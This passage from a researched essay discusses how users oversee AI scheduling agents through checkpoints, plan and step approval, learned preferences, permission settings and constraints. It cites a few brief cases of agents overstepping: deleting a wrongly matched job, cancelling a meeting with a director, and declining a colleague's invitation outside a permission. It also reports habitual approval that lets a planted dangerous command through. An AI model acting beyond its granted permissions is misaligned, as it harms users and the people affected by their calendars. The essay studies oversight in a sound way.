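| After the room is booked, and at the end | 61.9 | 28.7 |
| After every step | 56.6 | 35.5 |

With the weaker agent, Dana should check the time before the agent uses it. This adds 10 seconds, but it keeps the agent from spending two minutes on a room and invitations for the wrong hour. The early check is worthwhile only if the agent gets the time wrong in at least about 7% of cases, so with the better agent she should check only at the end.

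### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people from a university community. Each supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They supervised each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.54%. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to think about. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their flow.

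Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. At the accuracies the researchers assumed for their agents, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only waste time in those runs. The real time saving is therefore probably smaller, although first errors also tend to come early, where checkpoints help most. The experiment shows that some checking along the way is better than none. It does not show that the formula is needed to place the checks, because it did not test checkpoints in other places.

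A simulation suggests that the exact placement of checkpoints matters little when the steps are alike. The researchers compared their schedule with randomly placed checkpoints, across 5,000 runs for each frequency. Their schedule did only slightly better than random placement at its best frequency, so a designer who gets the number of checkpoints about right gets most of the benefit. Exact placement should matter more for a task like Dana's, where one step is much riskier than the others.

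### What a better agent changes

Zhou and colleagues assumed that their agents got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, which is probably lower than agents would achieve in late 2026. When they varied this accuracy for a 16-step image-editing task, the model put a checkpoint after nearly every step at 70% or below. The number of checkpoints fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check was left.

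A rough calculation shows how fast the checkpoints spread out. Suppose a long task has similar steps and rare errors. If the agent pauses every L steps, confirming takes C ÷ L seconds per step. An error turns up halfway between checkpoints on average, so the user inspects about L ÷ 2 steps and the agent redoes about L ÷ 2. If e is the chance of an error in any step, and inspecting and redoing one step take D and R seconds, the total is smallest when

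L ≈ √(2C ÷ (e × (D + R)))

With the times from the image-editing simulation (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect and 10 to redo), the best gap between checks is about 4 steps at 91% accuracy and 12 at 99%. The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so an agent has to make a quarter as many errors to go twice as long between checks.

People also give better agents longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 16-step task without error 85% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If Dana goes from asking her agent to schedule single meetings to asking it to reorganize a whole month, she will need the intermediate checkpoints again.

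### What the model leaves out

The model minimizes time and doesn't account for harm to anyone else. It counts sending invitations as an ordinary step that the agent can redo in 60 seconds, but five people may have rearranged their day by then.

Suppose a wrong invitation wastes two minutes for each of the five others, or 600 seconds in total. If the better agent checks with Dana only at the end, the expected time lost rises from 22.5 seconds to about 60, because a mistake about the time or the room reaches everyone before she sees it. It rises to about 32 seconds if the agent checks after choosing the time, and stays at 28.7 if it checks after booking the room. (These figures ignore mistakes in the sending itself, which do the same harm in all three cases.) Counting the others' time therefore moves the best point for the check from after the invitations go out to just before.

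Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding money, risk and emotional harm to the formula. They also suggest requiring some checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking somebody after an irreversible action notifies them but gives them no control over it.

The model also counts the time the agent spends redoing work as the user's time. That was fair in the experiment, where people sat and waited, and execution took up 78% of the total. Dana would do something else while the agent worked. Its repeated work would then take very little of her time, but every checkpoint would interrupt her, which could easily be worse than the 10 seconds she spends confirming. Both differences favour fewer checkpoints, placed where a mistake would do real damage.

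### Approving the plan

An agent can show the user its plan before it starts, instead of pausing partway. This catches misunderstandings about the goal, which would otherwise spoil every later step. But it only works if people can recognize a bad plan, which they often can't.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent's plan for one task, booking a television repair for 6 pm the next day, was flawed. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 90% and 97% of people trusted it anyway.

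Editing the agent's plan sometimes made things worse. The agent's plan for changing a set of weekday alarms was perfect, and with no human involvement it succeeded 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan but not check the steps, success fell to 75%. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its own success rates are long out of date, but people are probably still as ready to believe a plausible plan.

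Users of Anthropic's programming agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that they read the plans, perhaps because plans deal with matters they care about, though it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. In about 400,000 sessions that a language model classified for Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

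Dana's meeting would probably divide in a similar way. She knows who has to be there and whose other meetings may move, and she doesn't care which room they use. She most needs to check the time, but a plan written before the agent has read the calendars can't include it. For scheduling, the most useful plan to approve is one the agent offers after it has found a time but before it has told anyone.

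### Approving each step

Step approval can catch errors that don't appear in the plan. In a travel task from He and colleagues, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the plan unchanged, success rose from 6% to 23% when people reviewed each action, though most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

A programmer may get hundreds of approval requests a day from a coding agent, and users of Claude Code approve 97% of them. Most of the requests are surely harmless, so even a careful reader would approve most of them. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared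 after 50 or more requests.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% looks like habit, since the stakes were the same throughout and can't easily explain it alone.

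Habit can also mislead the agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent update its estimate of its own accuracy from the user's responses. Suppose Dana's agent starts with a record of 8 good choices of time and 2 bad ones, an error rate of 20%. If she approves the next 18, the estimate falls to 7.1%, low enough for the agent to drop the early checkpoint. But if she tapped "yes" to all 18 without looking, those approvals would be no evidence that the agent can safely drop it.

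When the agent asks for approval to cancel a meeting, it should also give the meeting's name, the time and the other person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. A scheduling assistant could likewise pick the wrong meeting when Dana says "cancel my one-to-one", and she might not notice if the request only reads "Cancel the meeting?"

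### Watching and interrupting

As people get used to Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns.

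Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit that interpretation, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And the product required approval by default, so new users had less need to interrupt.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of surveyed software practitioners said they let the agent work with little active monitoring. Several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

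Reading the agent's log may not help much either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise an agent that used a web browser. One participant believed a log that listed three items added to a food order, when the basket held only two. Another task was to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

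The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With samples this small, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests showing Dana the invitation itself, with its date, room and guests, rather than an account of how the agent produced it.

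### From coding to calendars

Nearly all the usage data come from programming, so some may not apply to calendars. Habitual approval very probably happens with calendars too, because it seems to come from seeing many similar requests that are nearly always fine, and a busy calendar would produce such requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI search company Perplexity has identified the same weakness, so the problem isn't limited to one programming tool.

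The size of the effect is less certain. A programmer can see 50 requests in an afternoon, while Dana might get that many in two weeks. She can also judge "Move the 3 pm to 3:30?" more easily than most programmers can judge an unfamiliar command. But a harmful half-hour delay can look trivial, unlike a dangerous command, so Dana might read every word of the request and still approve it.

The preference for reviewing plans rather than actions should also carry over, because it depends on what the user knows, and Dana knows more about her colleagues than about room bookings.

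The move towards watching and interrupting is the finding least likely to apply to scheduling assistants. Anthropic points out that programmers can test and review software before they release it. A meeting can't be tested in advance, and an invitation reaches people almost as soon as the agent sends it, so the user has no time to interrupt. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled across its customers appeared to be irreversible. Its example was an email to a customer, and messages to other people are a large part of a scheduling assistant's job. People may still give these agents a lot of freedom, because sending meeting reminders was among the most autonomous kinds of work in the same sample, though a mistaken reminder does little harm.

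The best place for a compulsory checkpoint is therefore just before the first message that commits other people's time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends holding back only the steps that depend on the unapproved action, and reassessing them once the answer arrives. While the invitations await Dana's approval, her agent can keep a provisional hold on the room and draft the agenda. If she approves them two hours later, it should check the six calendars again before sending anything, because someone may have filled the slot.

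## What learned preferences entitle an agent to do

After Dana has approved enough meetings, her agent can often predict her answer before it asks. Suppose that after a year of watching her calendar, it is right 95% of the time when it predicts that she will decline an invitation. She has never told it to decline anything. On Monday a software vendor invites her to a demonstration, and the agent predicts that she will decline. It still has to decide whether it is allowed to decline for her.

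### Predicting a choice and having leave to make it

An agent can predict Dana's choices without having her permission to make them. Dana's husband may know exactly which letters she would sign, but that doesn't entitle him to sign them. Dana could also give permission to a new agent that knows nothing about her, for example by telling it to decline everything on Friday afternoons.

Suppose the agent predicts that Dana would decline 20 meetings a month, and it declines them all for her. It will be wrong about one, a kind of mistake that Horvitz's threshold accounts for. Dana would have declined the other 19 too, but she might have added a kind word, sent a colleague, or waited to see who else was going. The organizers also take each refusal as her decision, so she has to answer for refusals she may not know about.

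Dana probably wouldn't mind if the agent declined a vendor's demonstration for her. But if a colleague invited her to a farewell lunch, she would be appalled to learn that software had turned it down in her name, even if she would have declined because of a deadline. She would object to the agent making the decision, even though it correctly predicted her choice.

Dana's past choices are also an imperfect guide to what she wants. If she went to the budget meeting every week last spring because her deputy was on leave, her calendar shows that she attended but not the reason.

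### The Calendar Apprentice

The Calendar Apprentice, which Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in 1994, learned from ordinary calendar use. When a user entered a meeting, the program suggested details such as its length, place and day. The user accepted each suggestion or typed something else, and the program learned from either response. It regularly rebuilt its decision trees from recent meetings and turned them into rules. A rule might be that a meeting with one student lasts half an hour and takes place in the professor's office.

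Over about five user-years, the program learned several thousand such rules. Kozierok and Maes (1992) noted in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* that, in the project's early results, learned rules often did better than hand-programmed ones. But users still had to correct many suggestions, and the rules became less accurate around the start of a semester, when new classes changed everyone's schedule.

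The program was often wrong, so it made sense for the user to make the final decision. Bad suggestions took only a moment to overwrite and never reached anyone else, and the corrections improved the next set of rules. The program didn't need permission to decide anything, because it only filled in a form that the user was already completing.

### Two thresholds that the user sets

Kozierok and Maes wanted an agent that could start by making suggestions and later act alone. Their agent stored each scheduling situation as 32 facts about the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's week, along with what the user had done. For each new invitation, it found the five most similar past situations and predicted the action they best supported, giving closer matches more weight. It could explain a prediction by citing those situations.

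The agent also calculated its confidence:

confidence = [1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂) ÷ 5

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest past case in which the user took the predicted action, and d₂ is the distance to the closest in which she did something else. The numbers n₁ and n₂ count how many of the five cases fall on each side, leaving out any that are too dissimilar to be useful. (The agent treats n₂ as at least 1, and a negative result as 0.)

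Suppose four of the five cases are refusals, the closest at a distance of 2, and the fifth is an acceptance at a distance of 6. The agent's confidence that Dana will decline is then 0.92. For an unusual invitation, suppose only two cases are similar enough. Both are refusals, the closer one at a distance of 8, and the nearest acceptance is at 14. The agent's confidence is then only 0.43, partly because it has so few similar cases.

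The user sets two thresholds on this number. The agent suggests an action when the number is above the lower threshold, and acts without checking when it is above the higher one. If Dana chose 0.4 and 0.9, the agent would decline the first invitation and only suggest declining the second. She could also restrict it to meetings that were still some time away, to leave herself time to catch mistakes, and it could report what it had done.

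Kozierok and Maes tested the agents' predictions on several months of invented meetings for a professor, her director and six students. The agents made far fewer wrong predictions as they gained experience. Their confidence in correct predictions rose, while their confidence in wrong ones stayed low. Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a graph of past confidence and accuracy to help them choose the thresholds. They based most of the characters on real people but made up the replies to the invitations, so the test couldn't show whether anyone would choose sensible thresholds or be happy with the result.

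When Dana sets the higher threshold, she gives the agent permission to act whenever its confidence is above it. The agent couldn't get this permission from a prediction alone. The permission is rather open-ended, though, because it covers whatever the agent will be confident about in six months, which she can't know now.

### PTIME and preferences over whole schedules

Moving one meeting often means moving another, so a user may care less about a single time slot than about the week that results. SRI International, a research institute in California, built its calendar assistant around this idea. *PTIME* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011) describes how the program handled emailed meeting requests, reserved venues, scheduled events and worked with people who didn't use it.

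PTIME was most useful when no option satisfied everyone. Say Dana asks for 90 minutes with her director and a colleague on Tuesday afternoon, and the three of them have no such slot. She could accept an hour on Tuesday afternoon, take the full 90 minutes in the morning, or go ahead without the colleague. To rank such options, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007), in *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, scored each candidate schedule on seven criteria: the time, the length, overlaps, the location, who could attend, changes to existing meetings, and other people's preferences. The program combined the scores with this formula:

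F = Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ min(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first sum adds the scores on each criterion, zᵢ, weighted by that criterion's importance to the user, aᵢ. The second sum covers pairs of criteria. A positive aᵢⱼ means that two criteria are worth more together, and a negative one means that each can partly make up for the other. With seven criteria, the formula uses 28 numbers to represent a user's preferences.

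An invented example shows why the pairs matter. One slot is at the perfect time (1) but leaves out most of the people Dana needs (0.2), while another is fairly good on both (0.6 and 0.6). If the formula only added time and attendance, weighted equally, the two slots would tie at 0.6. But suppose Dana sees little point in a good time without the right people, so each criterion has a weight of 0.2 and the pair has a weight of 0.6. The first slot then scores 0.36, and the second still scores 0.6.

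PTIME first estimated these numbers from a few optional screens where the user could sort the criteria by importance. The program converted the answers into weights, then refined them through ordinary use. It typically showed about ten schedules, some chosen because they suited the user and others for variety. As with the Calendar Apprentice, the user made the choice, and PTIME adjusted the weights based on it.

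Before designing this model, Berry and colleagues interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI about how they scheduled meetings. People considered broadly similar factors but weighted them very differently, and some had rules that nobody else could have guessed, such as no late meetings on carpool days. The team also drew on earlier studies that found people won't put much effort into describing their preferences to a scheduling program unless it is easy and they expect to benefit, or they are required to. Even people who were confident in a program's decisions wanted to see the reasons for them.

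PTIME was part of CALO, a large project to build an office assistant that learns, so its evaluation mainly measured learning. The evaluation also covered how useful people thought the system was, but it provides limited evidence about trust and effort. In *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (2018), Yorke-Smith reports that most of the experiments simulated a period of use under controlled conditions, and that the team came to think it had paid too little attention to usefulness and usability. The weights could have become more accurate without saving anyone much work. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008), Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton studied trust among people testing CALO and argued that few people would adopt such agents without it.

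### Rare meetings and costly mistakes

A highly accurate agent can still do a lot of harm if its few mistakes involve important invitations. Suppose Dana gets 200 invitations a year, four of them from her director. One agent mishandles only the director's four, so it is 98% accurate. Another mishandles ten routine invitations and none of the director's, so it is 95% accurate. If a mistake does 1 unit of harm on a routine invitation and 50 on one from the director, the more accurate agent does 200 units of harm in a year and the less accurate one does 10.

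Learning from examples tends to produce the first agent. Most methods are designed to reduce the total number of mistakes, and mistakes on four invitations hardly affect that total. The agent also has very few examples showing that the director is different. In Kozierok and Maes's system, the distance between two people depends on how often the user has treated their meetings alike, so with few examples the system could rate a director's invitation as very similar to a vendor's of the same length and size. Tambe's Friday made a similar mistake when it cancelled a meeting with his director.

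The agent would gain experience too slowly for it to help. Its predictions about Dana's director need to reach 0.97 accuracy before it can cancel without asking. It would have to get about 99 right in a row to show this. At four predictions a year, that would take nearly 25 years, and Dana would very probably have a different director by then.

Language models have the advantage that they can predict, without Dana's history, that cancelling on a director is risky, because their training text describes how offices work. But they have to learn from Dana that this director is relaxed about changes and that one particular client never forgives them.

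*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheduling agent on ten artificial users with hidden priorities. The users belonged to two organizations, one of them a research laboratory. The agent faced 104 clashes for each user over a simulated year. In the main test, it had to accept one of five overlapping events each time and could look back at the previous 20 decisions.

GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38%. That is much better than guessing, which would be wrong 80% of the time, but the models barely improved with experience. GPT-5's error rate was only about 9% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first. The error rate of one agent with an added memory rose by 16% as the year went on.

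The same results look better if the agent only has to make a shortlist. When GPT-5 ranked the five events, the right one was on average less than one place from the top. Such an agent could save Dana time by showing her the two most likely events, but it would be poorly suited to deciding for her.

Li and colleagues then trained a model to keep a short written list of the user's priorities and revise it after each clash. Its error rate fell by 76% over the year, and its average error rate was 55% lower than the best alternative's. So the weakness looks fixable, and newer models may already be better. But the artificial users were easier to learn from than Dana would be, since their priorities didn't change and every clash had a single right answer.

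### When an agent's behaviour changes overnight

Electric Elves users were unsettled when learning changed an agent's behaviour without warning, even when the change was an improvement. This seems reasonable, because people plan around what they expect an agent to do. If Dana's agent has always asked her about vendor demonstrations, she may leave those requests unanswered until she has looked at her week, knowing that nothing will happen in the meantime.

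With a fixed threshold, the agent can change its behaviour without anybody changing a setting. Suppose Dana's threshold for acting is 0.9, and on Friday the agent's confidence that she would decline a demonstration is 0.89. She declines one more, the agent updates its records over the weekend, and its confidence reaches 0.91. On Monday it starts declining them itself. Dana might well have agreed to this, but she sees the agent start doing something new for no visible reason. Shneiderman worried about this unpredictability, and better learning makes it happen more often.

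Announcing every small update would be tiresome. Most of them only reorder suggestions, and Dana sees the new order anyway. The agent should announce changes to what it does without asking her. It could collect these into a weekly message and keep asking about demonstrations until she agrees to the change. That would delay some useful automation by a few days, which seems a small drawback.

### Asking now for use later

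An agent can also learn a preference by asking about it before it is needed. Dana can't answer questions at the clinic, but if her agent had asked in March whether she would rather delay a meeting or have it start without her, it would have her answer now.

In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask such questions. They wrote 284 standing rules for 20 artificial users, 40 of them about scheduling. One user, for example, avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. The agent first helped each user with a series of everyday tasks and could ask about anything as it worked. The user then went offline, and the agent had to handle new tasks using only what it had learned. Each new task depended on one rule, and only the agent's first relevant decision counted, since nobody would be there to correct it.

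The researchers ran eight models under four conditions. The table gives the share of the later tasks that three of them got right.

| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about asking | 15.0% | 22.2% | 20.1% |
| Told that it may ask about lasting preferences | 13.3% | 28.7% | 32.0% |
| Told to ask one such question in every session | 24.9% | 32.1% | 26.5% |
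| Given the relevant rule | 88.6% | 92.5% | 96.7% |

The agents could nearly always follow a user's rule once they had it, but they mostly failed without it. Instructing them to ask closed at most 15.5% of that gap for any model. Six of the eight models hardly ever asked when told that they could. Seven of the eight complied when told to ask in every session, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched one of the user's rules.

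The low scores in the first row partly reflect the study's design. Wu and colleagues kept a task only if an agent that knew the rule usually succeeded and one that didn't usually failed, so they selected for rules that are hard to guess. Real users have many ordinary preferences that an agent would get right by default, and they volunteer more information than these artificial users did. The agents' questioning is more telling than their scores. They asked few questions, and those were poorly aimed, even though about 72% of the rules had some connection to an earlier task, which gave the agents opportunities to ask.

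Even badly aimed questions might save some users time overall. Suppose a question takes Dana 10 seconds and has a 9% chance of revealing a useful rule, which the agent then has a 70% chance of applying correctly later, saving her ten minutes. The question saves her about 38 seconds on average, or 19 if only half of such rules come up. But she would have to answer about ten useless questions for every useful one, and would probably stop answering before she reached it. Some of the questions might also be intrusive. Wu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for asking could collect more personal information than its user expects, and they recommend letting users change and delete what it stores.

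Other recent tests mostly measure something different. Wu and colleagues compared their test with twelve others, including several that follow a user over many sessions. Some of these, such as VitaBench 2.0 and π-Bench, reward an agent for asking, but only when the answer helps with its current task. Developers who train agents to do well on such tests therefore have little reason to teach them to ask in March about a problem in June.

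### Whether a good enough model makes asking unnecessary

Imagine that all this improves, and Dana's agent comes to know her priorities as well as a secretary of ten years would. There is then a tempting argument that it should stop asking her:

1. The agent asks Dana a question in order to find out what she would choose.
2. A good enough model of Dana predicts her choice as reliably as her answer would reveal it.
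3. A question that tells the agent nothing new takes her attention for no benefit.
4. So an agent with a good enough model should act on its prediction and leave her alone.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute, and it follows from the value of information. The trouble is with the first two.

Premise 2 assumes that Dana's preferences stay the same long enough for the agent to learn them. The Calendar Apprentice's rules went out of date every semester. Kozierok and Maes proposed limiting their agent's memory partly because old entries might reflect habits the user had since dropped. Dana could change her mind about early meetings the week her child starts school, and her agent would have a year of evidence for her old preference. A better model could detect such changes sooner, perhaps from the school's emails, so this objection gets weaker as agents improve.

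Even a better model may be unable to predict a preference that doesn't exist yet. Berry and colleagues point out that asking people what they want can shape their preferences and even create them. PTIME therefore let users reject all the schedules it offered and revise their request, since seeing the options might have given them a better idea. Dana may never have considered whether she would rather give up her Wednesday lunch or her Friday afternoon. If the agent asks her, her answer could depend on what it shows her. The agent might still guess what she would say, but if the wording of the question would change her answer, she has no settled preference to discover, and the agent would be making the choice for her.

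Premise 1 is the weakest of the three, although it sounds the least controversial. Asking Dana is also how the agent gets her consent. Her "yes" makes the refusal her own, and being asked gives her a chance to say "yes, but let me ring him first". A prediction does neither, however accurate, so she could object to the agent declining the farewell lunch even though it had correctly predicted her choice.

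One objection is that constant asking defeats the purpose of delegation. If Dana has to approve every refusal, she might as well decline the meetings herself. She would also soon start approving requests without reading them, which would hardly count as consent. People who employ a secretary don't expect to be consulted about every vendor who requests a meeting.

That reply is right about how often to ask, but it doesn't show that premise 1 is true. The secretary can decline vendors because the employer has at some point delegated that job, either explicitly or by knowingly letting the secretary do it. Dana can do the same by giving a standing permission, meaning consent in advance to a class of actions. The agent's predictions then help it choose well within what she has permitted and identify which permissions are worth requesting. After she has declined her sixth demonstration in a row,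 it could ask, "Should I decline these from now on?" That question is much better targeted than most of those in Wu and colleagues' test, because it is based on something she has repeatedly done.

At the clinic, Dana can't answer and may never have given any relevant permission. The agent has to rely more on predicting what she would want, much as a doctor treating an unconscious patient relies on what the patient would probably want. But the doctor may act on that prediction only because of the emergency, and only to give treatment that can't wait. By the same reasoning, the agent could delay the 3 pm meeting by 15 minutes based on a good guess, but it couldn't cancel next week's meeting with the director, because it can ask Dana about that tonight.

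## Permissions, stopping and undoing

Suppose Dana has allowed her agent to decline vendor demonstrations. It also declines a colleague's demonstration because the invitation looked similar. Dana could have prevented this with a narrower permission. If she had been watching, she might have stopped the agent before it sent the refusal. Now she can only write to the colleague and ask to come after all.

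She can therefore control the agent in three ways: by setting limits beforehand, stopping an action under way, or reversing it afterwards. A limit works even while her phone is in her bag, but she has to think of it in advance. She can stop an action only if she is watching at the right moment, and reverse it only if it is reversible and she notices it in time.

Stopping is usually the weakest of the three controls for a single calendar change, because an agent can notify five people in about a second. It is more useful for slow work, such as the auctions that picked speakers for research meetings in Electric Elves, which could run for days. Scerri and colleagues gave users a tool for watching the bids and stepping in. People chose the speaker in two of seven auctions, because of unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

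Stopping an agent halfway can also cause problems. If Dana halts hers after it has cancelled the 3 pm meeting but before it has sent out the new time, six people have no meeting on their calendars. The agent can avoid this by moving the existing event instead of cancelling it and creating another.

### Which calendar actions the user can undo

Software can restore only the calendar entry after a change. To undo the change completely, Dana would also have to correct what people believe about the schedule and reverse what they have done since.

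| Action | What the agent can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a private hold | The free slot | Almost nothing, unless somebody saw Dana as busy and chose another time |
| Accepting an invitation | Her earlier lack of a reply | The organizer has counted on her |
| Delaying a meeting | The original time | People who rearranged their day have to do it again |
| Declining an invitation | Her place, if there is still room | The organizer knows she refused |
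| Cancelling a meeting | A new invitation for the same time | People have read the cancellation and filled the slot |
| Telling colleagues that she is at a clinic | Nothing | They know |

The last row is easy to overlook because the message doesn't change the calendar. If an agent delays the meeting and sends a message explaining why, Dana can partly reverse the delay, but she can't take back the message.

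Most of these actions also become harder to reverse as time passes. Suppose the agent cancels a meeting by mistake, and each of the five others has a 5% chance of reading the notice in any minute. The chance that nobody has read it is 28% after five minutes and 8% after ten. The agent could hold the notice back for ten minutes so that Dana can withdraw it, but at 2:30 that would use a third of the time her colleagues have left to make other plans.

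Scerri and colleagues suggested, as future work, letting an agent make a decision that its user could then reverse. We can use Horvitz's formula to estimate how much freedom this would justify. In the original example, with a harm of 1 and a benefit of 0.6, the threshold for delaying the meeting rather than doing nothing was 62.5%. Suppose the harm of an unwanted delay falls to 0.1 if Dana notices and reverses it soon enough. If she has an 80% chance of doing so, the average harm is 0.28 and the threshold falls to about 32%. If she is at the clinic and has only a 20% chance, the threshold is still about 58%, so an undo button justifies little extra freedom while she can't see her phone.

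### Rules the agent cannot outweigh

Limits don't have this weakness, since Dana can set them months earlier. Electric Elves let its users set limits through constraints, which are rules that forbid or require something in stated circumstances, whatever the agent calculates.

Scerri and colleagues added constraints because users sometimes knew more about their own habits than the designers did, but few could express that knowledge as probabilities and rewards. Constraints let users tell Friday about their habits directly instead of waiting for it to learn from experience.

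Users could set four kinds of constraint. They could forbid a state, forbid an action in a given state, require a state, or require an action. Some users forbade the assistant, Friday, to move meetings to lunchtime. In the constraint tool, they described the forbidden state as one in which the meeting time was 12 pm, which ruled out any delay that would make a meeting start then. Others specified situations in which Friday could take no action except asking. For example, someone who always answers questions when in the office at the time of a meeting could insist that Friday ask in that case.

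The agent's plan must have zero probability of ever reaching a state the user forbids, and it must be certain to reach any state the user requires. To guarantee this, the agent has to work backwards from the forbidden states.

Suppose Dana has banned meetings at noon and is running late for one at 11:30. She has also forbidden the agent to cancel this meeting, start it without her or leave the others waiting, so the agent has to move it. The director's office is holding a 2 pm slot, but only until 11:30.

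- **At 11:45**, if the agent has already delayed the meeting once and Dana still isn't there, the 2 pm slot has gone. The only move left is another 15-minute delay, to noon. Every available action breaks a rule, so the agent treats the whole situation as forbidden.
- **At 11:30**, a 15-minute delay might lead to that situation. The agent therefore treats this delay as forbidden too, although 11:45 isn't lunchtime, and takes the 2 pm slot.

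The ordinary algorithm for solving a Markov decision process keeps one number for each state, its expected utility. Scerri and colleagues' version keeps three values:

- **F** is true if the agent might break a ban from this state onwards.
- **N** is the set of requirements that the agent is certain to satisfy.
- **U** is the expected utility.

On each pass, the algorithm works out these values for every action available in a state. F is true if the state or the action breaks a ban, or if F is true for any state that could come next. N contains the requirements that the state or the action satisfies, plus any that all the possible next states satisfy. The algorithm then compares the actions by F first, N second and U last, so it prefers a plan worth 5 that respects every ban to a plan worth 500 that might break one.

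A large penalty would be weaker than a ban. If a noon meeting had a penalty of 100, an action with a 1% chance of causing one would reduce expected utility by only 1, and the agent would take that action for a benefit of 2. A ban also protects Dana from an overconfident agent, because if she has banned it from cancelling on her director, it can't do so however confident it is.

Rules can conflict. Dana might ban noon meetings and also require the agent to fit in the director's meeting today, when he is free only at noon. Bans outrank requirements in this system, so the agent would not schedule the meeting. The algorithm can detect such a conflict, so the agent can tell Dana while she can still change one of the rules.

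Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the algorithm's plan obeys the constraints whenever that is possible. The proof covers the agent's model of the world, so it doesn't help if that model is wrong. The lunchtime rule is fairly safe because it depends only on the clock. A rule about what to do when the user is in the office depends on Friday's sensors, which were sometimes wrong. The proof also can't show that a user has written the right rule. If the director is flying at five and only noon is free, Dana might well give up her lunch, but her agent will follow the rule and keep lunch free.

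### Permission settings in 2026

Current products mostly offer a short list of choices instead of a language for writing rules. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four settings for a connected app: always ask, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or take any supported action. When ChatGPT asks, the user may be able to deny the action, allow it once, allow it along with future low-risk actions, or always allow such actions. The available choices depend on the app and the account.

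OpenAI says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information, or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an invitation and editing or deleting a record. Much of a scheduling assistant's work fits that description, so a user who allows only low-risk actions may get questions about most changes to her meetings.

These settings and the Electric Elves constraints can depend on different things. Dana can give ChatGPT more freedom with her personal calendar than with her work one, because each connected account can have its own setting. But the listed settings don't vary with the time of day or the people invited, so she can't use them to ban lunchtime meetings. She can type the rule into the chat, but then she relies on the model to keep following it, whereas Friday removed the noon option before it chose an action.

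On the other hand, almost anyone can choose from a list of four options, while few people would enjoy writing constraints. The Electric Elves users were mostly researchers who worked on agents. The natural compromise would be to let Dana state her rule in ordinary language. The software would then turn it into a fixed check and show her the check before applying it.

Dana may not be the only one who decides when the assistant needs her approval. In employer-managed workspaces, OpenAI doesn't offer members "always allow" as a lasting permission for these actions. For agents that companies build for their staff, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that actions which change something need human approval by default, but that the agent's author can configure this. A colleague could therefore set up an agent that asks for an employee's approval less often than she would like.

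OpenAI's page on app permissions doesn't mention Dots, and the rules for Dots described earlier don't settle what one may do with a meeting.

According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's Muse can propose an action, but a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user. The user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* adds that the user can give Muse access to email without permission to send it, and that Muse keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. A permission such as "move meetings this afternoon only" would be close to what Dana needs at the clinic.

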